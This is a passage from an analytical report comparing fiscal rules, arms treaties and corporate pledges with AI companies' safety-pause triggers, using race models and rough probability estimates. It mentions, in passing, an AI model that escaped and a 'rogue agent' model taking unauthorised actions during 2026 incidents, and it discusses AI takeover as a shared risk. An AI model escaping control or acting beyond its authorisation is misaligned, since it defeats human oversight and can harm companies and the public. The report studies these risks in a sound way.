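All eight company promises came under pressure within three years, while the eleven government promises went a median of 11 years before coming under pressure. Promises that gave way usually did so slowly. Eight of them lasted about three years or more after the pressure began, so surviving the first few weeks is only weak evidence that a promise will hold.

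### How much nineteen cases can show

These cases are hand-picked, and many are famous because they failed. They are also not independent, since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was part of the pressure in six of them, including German budgets and Enel's coal plants. Promises that never came under pressure are missing, a problem that also affects the counts of alliance treaties.

Five features might explain the outcomes: an outside enforcer, rivals under the same rule, a measurable trigger, a respected exit condition, and difficulty in changing or leaving the commitment. If none of them mattered, and each had an independent 5% chance of seeming to matter by luck, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. Anyone judging whether a trigger was measurable also knows how the case ended, which could bias the judgment.

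A simpler explanation for some of the successes is that keeping the promises required little sacrifice. Switzerland had little debt, Enel's penalty was small, and Anthropic and OpenAI could build the missing safeguards quickly. American help for Taiwan, which risked war with China, is the main exception.

### Enforcers outside the promiser

An outside enforcer made a clear difference in two cases. Germany's constitutional court struck down the budget that had moved pandemic borrowing into later years, and Enel's bondholders received extra interest without anyone having to assess the company's excuse. Neither outcome required the promiser's consent. The EU also had a commission and a court, but its finance ministers kept the power to vote on penalties and never imposed one.

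Several promises held without an enforcer, at least for some years. The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed SALT II, which no court could have enforced, and Swiss legislators kept their spending cap. An enforcer helps, but the cases do not show that a promise needs one.

*When and why do countries break their national fiscal rules?* (Reuter, 2017) covers a larger sample of 51 rules in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2015. Governments were significantly more likely to comply when independent bodies monitored and enforced the rule and could raise an alert during the year. An independent body or parliament monitored 60% of the rules but could enforce only 15%. The government itself was the enforcer for another 65%, and the rest had no specific enforcer.

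These are associations, and a government that intends to comply may be more willing to accept a strong monitor. Reuter also found that the business cycle had no significant effect on compliance. That suggests governments broke the deficit rules about as often in ordinary years as in recessions, so crises may explain less of the noncompliance than governments tend to claim.

### Rivals bound by the same rule

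Six of the promises required restraint that a rival outside the rule could benefit from. The United States gave up missiles that China could build, and Russia's neighbours gave up mines that Russia was using. BP, Google and Anthropic each gave up something that competitors could still do. All five promises were abandoned, and Anthropic cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. OpenAI partly kept the sixth, a promise to halt work on a Critical model, but doing so took only weeks.

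The naval limits, SALT II and New START bound the main rivals to each other and lasted for years despite great hostility. Of the five features, binding the main rivals tracks the outcomes best. There are exceptions. Norway, for example, has stayed in the landmine ban even though it borders Russia, which has not joined.

Some commitments failed even though they bound every rival. The banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance made the same promise, but any of them could leave without penalty and escape the political attacks. EU finance ministers were all subject to the same deficit limit, which made them lenient with one another.

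### Triggers that outsiders can measure

Whether outsiders could measure a promise seems to have affected how it failed more than whether it failed. Anyone could check BP's production target or the French deficit, and both BP and France retreated in public. Failures were less public when outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI never published how it divided its chips, and if the American account is right, Russia tested a banned missile for years while denying it.

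In arms control, a measurable limit also reassured the other side. The warhead count under New START became uncertain once inspections stopped, but each country could still observe the other's silos by satellite, and neither seems to have exceeded the missile limit.

The EU's exit condition shows most clearly that a measurable trigger is not enough to make a commitment hold. Output passed its pre-pandemic level and the statistics were public, but the Commission still extended the suspension. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, both acted on capability thresholds that outsiders could not measure, because they treated their own uncertainty as a reason for caution. A measurable trigger gives critics better evidence, but this helps only if someone is able to use that evidence.

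### Exit conditions that promisers respect

Respecting an exit condition is a poor predictor of whether a commitment held, because restoring the rule on time is part of keeping the commitment.

The promisers in these cases still tended to delay. Germany and Switzerland both postponed their repayments, and the EU brought back its limits a year after its own condition was met. OpenAI instead restarted its largest training run, on its own judgement, 23 days before another model escaped.

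When a government suspends a budget rule, meeting the exit condition brings back an unwelcome restraint, so the government is tempted to delay. When an AI company pauses training, meeting the exit condition ends the restraint, so the company is tempted to hurry. In both cases, someone other than the promiser should judge whether the condition has been met, but the AI case needs protection against ending the pause too early.

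### The cost of changing or leaving

A company's board can usually drop a pledge at once. BP, Google and Anthropic rewrote or removed theirs with no notice period, and banks could leave their alliance on the day they announced it. Government rules lasted longer when changing them required a large majority or unanimity. The two-thirds requirement protected Germany's debt brake through five years of crises, and the EU's 3% deficit and 60% debt limits survived every reform because changing them takes unanimity.

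SALT II is evidence to the contrary, since it lasted nearly seven years under pressure without ever coming into force. Reuter also found that governments complied more with rules in coalition agreements than one might expect of such informal promises. This may be because the parties that make a coalition agreement have to govern under it themselves, and a disappointed partner can bring the government down.

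Nearly all treaties leave governments some way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that 70% of a sample of international agreements allow withdrawal and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. Having an exit therefore explains little about which agreements fail.

The terms of exit may matter more. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that longer notice periods are more common in treaties whose members would gain by cheating. Notice periods can also give domestic opponents of withdrawal time to act. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked the notice in March 2017 after a South African court ruled that the government should have sought parliament's approval first.

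Longer notice periods could also discourage states from joining, although *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) noted that researchers knew little about how such terms affect participation.

Under California's law on AI safety frameworks, a large developer that materially modifies its framework has thirty days afterward to publish the new text with a justification. The public can therefore learn of the change only after the company has made it.

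### What an escape clause should cost

Theory suggests that an escape clause works best when the penalty for using it is moderate. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that gain from open trade but sometimes face sudden domestic pressure to protect an industry. Either may temporarily break the rules if it publicly accepts a penalty. The other tolerates this because it may want to do the same later.

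Suppose a government would gain 1 by breaking the agreement in nine years out of ten and 10 in the tenth, and that preserving the agreement is worth 8.

- If using the escape clause costs 0.5, the government uses it every year, and the agreement restrains nothing.
- If it costs 3, the government complies in ordinary years, and in the bad year it pays and then returns to the agreement.
- If it costs 9, paying in the bad year leaves the government with 10 − 9 + 8 = 9, while walking out leaves it with 10, so it walks out. Such an agreement has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

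The trade record fits the claim that governments use an escape clause less when doing so carries a penalty. Between 1950 and 1994 they used the main escape clause in the world trade rules only 150 times, because exporters could demand compensation or retaliate. They used an easier route, duties against goods sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

Several of the nineteen cases also fit this pattern. Governments gave up almost nothing by using the EU's clause, and they kept it active for nearly four years. Swiss legislators had to record their emergency spending in an account that their successors must repay, and the cap survived. The landmine ban has no escape clause. Five members withdrew, and Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw during the war, declared a suspension that the treaty does not provide for. Anthropic had a clause, but using it would have meant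 arguing in public that its own models added little danger, and it removed the promise instead. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knows the outcome can usually describe a clause as too easy or too hard to use, to match what happened.

Rosendorff and Milner observed that arms treaties seldom have escape clauses and suggested that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have each suspended an arms treaty that had no provision for suspension. An enemy's conduct can evidently create the same need for relief as a failing industry. The London naval treaty of 1930 had an escalator clause that allowed such relief, and Britain used it in 1936 without leaving the treaty.

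### Rewriting instead of breaking

Promisers clearly or allegedly broke the terms of six of the nineteen promises: the EU deficit limit in 2003, France's promise to Czechoslovakia, the INF Treaty, New START's inspections, the landmine ban in Ukraine's case, and OpenAI's computing pledge. In eight others, they rewrote the terms or withdrew as the rules allowed. If only breaches count as failures, 13 of the 19 promises held (68%), but the original demands survived the pressure, at least in large part, in only about five (26%).

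AI companies often revise their safety commitments, and mostly in one direction. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments from twelve developers' safety frameworks through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company, then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

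About 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes and left out 30% altogether. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, and the documents included Anthropic's own. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and nobody else coded them independently. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the imbalance between weakening and strengthening is large.

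A company can also weaken a promise when it defines terms it had left open. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have set its not yet defined upper safety levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A count of deleted promises would miss such a change because it would look like an addition.

### Telling a repair from a retreat

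A rule rewritten after experience may be better than the original. The EU's original Pact could force spending cuts in a slump, and Anthropic's scientists could not reliably tell when a model had crossed some thresholds. Public text is also an imperfect guide to conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes.

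A change to a commitment is more likely to be a repair than a retreat if it came before the pressure and the new rule is as strict as the old one.

| Change | Before the pressure? | Does the new rule demand as much? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Pact, 2005 | No | No |
| BP's output plan, 2023 | No | No |
| Banks' guidelines, April 2025 | No | No |
| German defence exemption, 2025 | No | No |
| Epidemics added to Poland's escape clause, 2020 | No | Yes, outside epidemics |
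| Anthropic's wider escape clause, October 2024 | Yes | No |
| One-year limit on the EU's escape clause, 2024 | Yes | More |
| Removal of Anthropic's pause, February 2026 | Before any trigger, but with the higher thresholds in sight | Less restraint, more reporting |

A change that fails on both counts is probably a retreat, though the German defence exemption seems to be an exception, since the drafters of 2009 would presumably have accepted it. Anthropic's pause shows a weakness in the timing question, because a promiser who sees pressure coming can change the rule just before it arrives. The change should come before the promiser has reason to expect the rule to bind soon.

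Outsiders can answer the second question only if they know what changed. Zhu found that California and EU law require companies to justify revisions to their frameworks, but the justification need not list each change. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up comparison with every revision of its policy, so it would not be hard for other companies to do the same.

OpenAI's next revision of its framework will be a useful test. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework while much of its work on Astra was still on hold. Days earlier, Anthropic, which no longer had a rule requiring a pause, had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The contrast suggests that OpenAI's written rule still mattered, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI was also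 answering for the Hugging Face breach.

The timing of OpenAI's rewrite counts against it, but the old text barely specified the Critical safeguards and needed work. If the new version specifies them and still requires a halt until they are in place, it will have fixed the old text.

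## How likely an AI slowdown trigger is to hold

OpenAI's hold on Astra in August 2026 is the closest a slowdown trigger has come to working as written, but it lasted only weeks. The slowdowns that Amodei and Altman discuss might have to last much longer. We can't tell from one partial success how often such a trigger would work, but we can list what would have to go right and put rough odds on each part.

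### Four steps that must all succeed

For an AI slowdown trigger to hold, the company must leave the rule in place until a dangerous model arrives, and someone must recognise that the model has crossed the threshold. The company must then slow down and stay slow until its safeguards are ready.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.168, so the trigger would work about one time in six, even though each step has at least an even chance.

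| Step | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this step were certain | Overall chance if this step were 0.2 less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rewrites the rule first | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Someone recognises the threshold | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| The company acts | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| The slowdown lasts long enough | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The probability that the trigger holds is most sensitive to duration, whether raised or lowered, because duration has the lowest starting figure. If a company always acted on a threshold it recognised, the overall probability would rise only to 0.21.

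The 0.6 applies only to companies that have a rule they could rewrite, and few do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies in 2025 on whether their policies put development on hold when safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta promised to stop only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise could lapse if a rival had an equally dangerous model.

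The duration of a slowdown is also hard to judge because nobody has agreed what "ready" means. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on this, but expects that a survey today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. Until there is an agreed test, the company decides when the slowdown ends.

Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Averages taken from separate cases can mislead, because one cause may affect every step. Suppose that half the time a company's rivals are far behind, and the four steps have chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.8. The other half of the time rivals are close, and the chances are 0.3, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.2. The averages are the same as in the table, and multiplying them gives 17%, but the trigger works 29% of the time.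 Nearly all of those successes come when rivals are far behind.

Raising the chance of one step can also lower the chance of others. A stricter rule might raise the chance of a long enough slowdown from 0.5 to 0.7. But it would also give the company more reason to rewrite the rule and more reason not to notice a crossing, as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's old policy. If the chance that the rule survives fell to 0.4 and the chance that a crossing is noticed fell to 0.6, the stricter rule would lower the total chance to 0.13.

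### What rivals do to the odds

One company's pause does little good if another company builds the same dangerous model. If three companies each had a 17% chance of keeping their triggers, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would keep them would be less than 0.5%. In practice the companies watch each other, which can make restraint easier or harder.

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

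A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. These balance when

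s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger because each team has less chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Reducing enmity between teams helps in every case. With five teams that know no one's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

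Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risk. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

This is a weak argument against letting outside evaluators into AI companies, because the teams in the model choose once, cannot see one another's precautions and cannot make agreements. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. In their model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

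The result depends on the size of the shared risk of disaster. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the disaster rate is below 0.5 on the same scale, neither firm will hold back permanently. Above 1, endless racing no longer makes sense for either firm. Between 0.5 and 1, either permanent restraint or endless racing can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

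When firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, restraint in that middle range lasts only if the hidden period is short, because the longer a firm can cheat in secret, the larger the lead it builds before its rival can respond. Evaluators who reported promptly would shorten that period.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, which fits an AI takeover better than a data breach. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which the setback falls on the player who took the risks and becomes more likely the more often that player takes them. Neither model includes shareholders, a regulator or a company's published promises.

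Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much one company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. Gan assumed that three companies racing at full speed would go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit that suited all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall only to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from a common limit.

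These figures depend heavily on the assumed starting risk of 75%. If it is 25%, a common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. In both cases each company would gain by speeding up again after agreeing to slow down, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

### A six-week delay against a lead of a few months

Suppose the leading American company is two or three months ahead, which fits Amodei's account of the race, and it stops all its work for six weeks (about 1.4 months) while its rivals carry on. Its lead would shrink from two months to 0.6, or from three months to 1.6, a loss of roughly two-thirds or half.

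Anthropic's pretraining delay costs less than this, so it is a weak test of whether the company would accept a complete stop.

A company with a lead of two or three months would be nine or ten months behind after a complete stop of a year. On this arithmetic, it can pause alone for at most two or three months before it loses first place. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives similar limits. A leading company might have 2 to 9 months of lead to use for safety, the US government could secure 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation could provide ten years.

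A company that loses first place can still win the market. In Gan's model, each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%. If one of three equally advanced companies fell six weeks behind, its chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from 33% to 31%. A year's delay would cut it to 17%. Gan chose the 8% figure to fit an assumed pace of racing, so these results are only a guide, but they suggest that a short pause would reduce a company's chances only slightly and that the loss would grow steadily with the length of the delay.

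Falling behind may also make a company less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants played rival companies over an average of ten rounds. Each round they chose safe or unsafe development, and the player who had taken the most development steps by the end won. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. A game between strangers is very different from decision-making in a real company, but the result matches what Armstrong and colleagues predicted. If it carries over, a company that pauses alone until its rivals pass it might be less careful when it resumes work than it was before.

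The same arithmetic applies between countries, with one difference. Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, so an American pause would slow them too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as a reason for the United States to slow down by itself. If the lead is *L* months, the pause is *D* months, and a share *f* of Chinese progress depends on copying, the lead left at the end is

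L − (1 − f)D

With a nine-month lead, the middle of Amodei's range, the United States would be three months behind after a year's pause if *f* were zero, and still a month ahead if *f* were a third. A year is therefore roughly the longest pause that American companies could take together without a deal with China, and the margin depends on *f*, a share nobody has measured well.

### What forecasters expected

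Most published forecasts are about whether a pause would happen, and few are about whether it would hold. On questions that the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) opened in March 2024, 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026, and a 10% chance that three or more leading companies would jointly commit to constrain their models' abilities by then.

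Neither happened in time. But OpenAI paused part of its training seven months after the deadline, and Anthropic did so within weeks of it. On another site, play-money traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause capabilities research before 2027, according to an early 2025 copy of the market page *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. They gave a 5% chance that an international pause would be in force at the start of 2028. Forecasts made before the July breach probably understate the chance of short pauses.

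Government action looks more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, which ended on 10 June 2026, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

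Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare. The episode suggests a government can act within days but may not keep a restriction in place for long.

### Three kinds of trigger

The estimates below assume that the trigger exists and that a model actually crosses its threshold by the end of 2028. The trigger holds if every company it covers stops the restricted work until the safeguards are in place. The figures are judgements, and the ranges are wide because there is little evidence.

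| Trigger | Chances of the four steps, if safeguards take a year | Product | Range, if safeguards take a year | Range, if they take a few weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's revisable policy | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 4% | 2–10% | 10–35% |
| Mutual pledge with outside checks | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 11% | 5–20% | 25–50% |
| Statute with a regulator | 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.6 | 27% | 15–40% | 35–60% |

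For one company's revisable policy, the closest benchmark is the six promises that a rival not bound by the rule could exploit. Only OpenAI's held even in part. A standard correction for small samples adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives a 13% chance of holding if OpenAI's partial halt counts as a failure and 25% if it counts as a success. The range for a short stop extends a little higher because Anthropic and OpenAI both put safeguards in place when these took only weeks. No company has stopped for a year, and the prospect of having to do so helped persuade Anthropic to drop its promise.

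**A mutual pledge with outside checks** deserves a higher estimate than one company's pledge, because the naval treaties, SALT II and New START held for years between rivals. Outside evaluators should also make a crossing harder to miss or hide, so recognition has the highest chance of any step for this kind of pledge. But the banks' alliance collapsed when members could leave without penalty, and AI companies would face the same kind of antitrust threat that the banks did. A pledge among American companies also leaves out the Chinese ones. The estimated range would be lower still if the evaluators could not publish what they found.

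If the trigger were set in a statute, companies could not rewrite it themselves, and a regulator could order them to stop. Governments have obeyed their own fiscal rules in about 50–60% of ordinary years, which is a reasonable ceiling on the chance that a law holds when the government that passed it may come to regret it. The main danger is the government's rivalry with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. A statutory limit could survive several years of pressure and then be loosened for security reasons, as Germany's debt brake was.

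The statute's advantage shrinks because Congress may not pass it in time. The experts gave a 25% chance of a government restriction on a release by 2028, which is a generous estimate for a law that can stop training. Multiplying that by the statute's 27% gives about 7%, not far above the 4% for a company policy. OpenAI's policy already exists, so improving it is worthwhile even for someone who thinks legislation would work much better.

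### Where the benchmarks mislead

A government that exceeds its deficit limit in one year can return to it later, and the lasting damage is some extra debt. If a company trains a model past a threshold and thieves copy the model, or it escapes, restoring the rule afterwards will not undo the harm. Several cases that count as "suspended" in the fiscal record would therefore count as failures for an AI trigger. For example, the EU brought its fiscal limits back a year late with modest harm, but an AI slowdown that began a year late might be useless.

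Average compliance is also a poor measure when one failure can matter so much. A fiscal rule that holds nine times out of ten still achieves most of its purpose. If an AI trigger had the same 90% chance of holding each time, and companies crossed five thresholds, the chance of it holding all five times would be only 59%. The risk is lower if companies set their thresholds well below the level of real danger, since the trigger could then fail without causing harm.

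Other differences make an AI trigger more likely to hold. Most of the corporate cases concern money, and BP had little to fear from a rival's extra oil. A catastrophe caused by one AI company could hurt all of them, and Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that a larger shared risk makes restraint easier to sustain. Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5. Two close competitors therefore stopped some of their training within weeks of each other, without an agreement to do so.

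An incident that frightened every leading company might raise a mutual pledge's chance of holding above the ranges in the table while the fear lasted. Relying on such an incident is uncomfortable, and a serious one may not come in time. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then. Fear can also make companies and governments less willing to slow down, if they fear a rival more than the technology.

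The pauses of 2026 all lasted weeks, and success in a short pause is weak evidence that a company would complete a long one. If a paused company has a 95% chance each week of staying paused for another, it will complete a four-week pause 81% of the time but a year-long pause only 7% of the time. For an even chance of lasting the year, the weekly figure would have to be 98.7%, and the company would then complete four weeks 95% of the time, so two or three short pauses are too few to distinguish between these companies.
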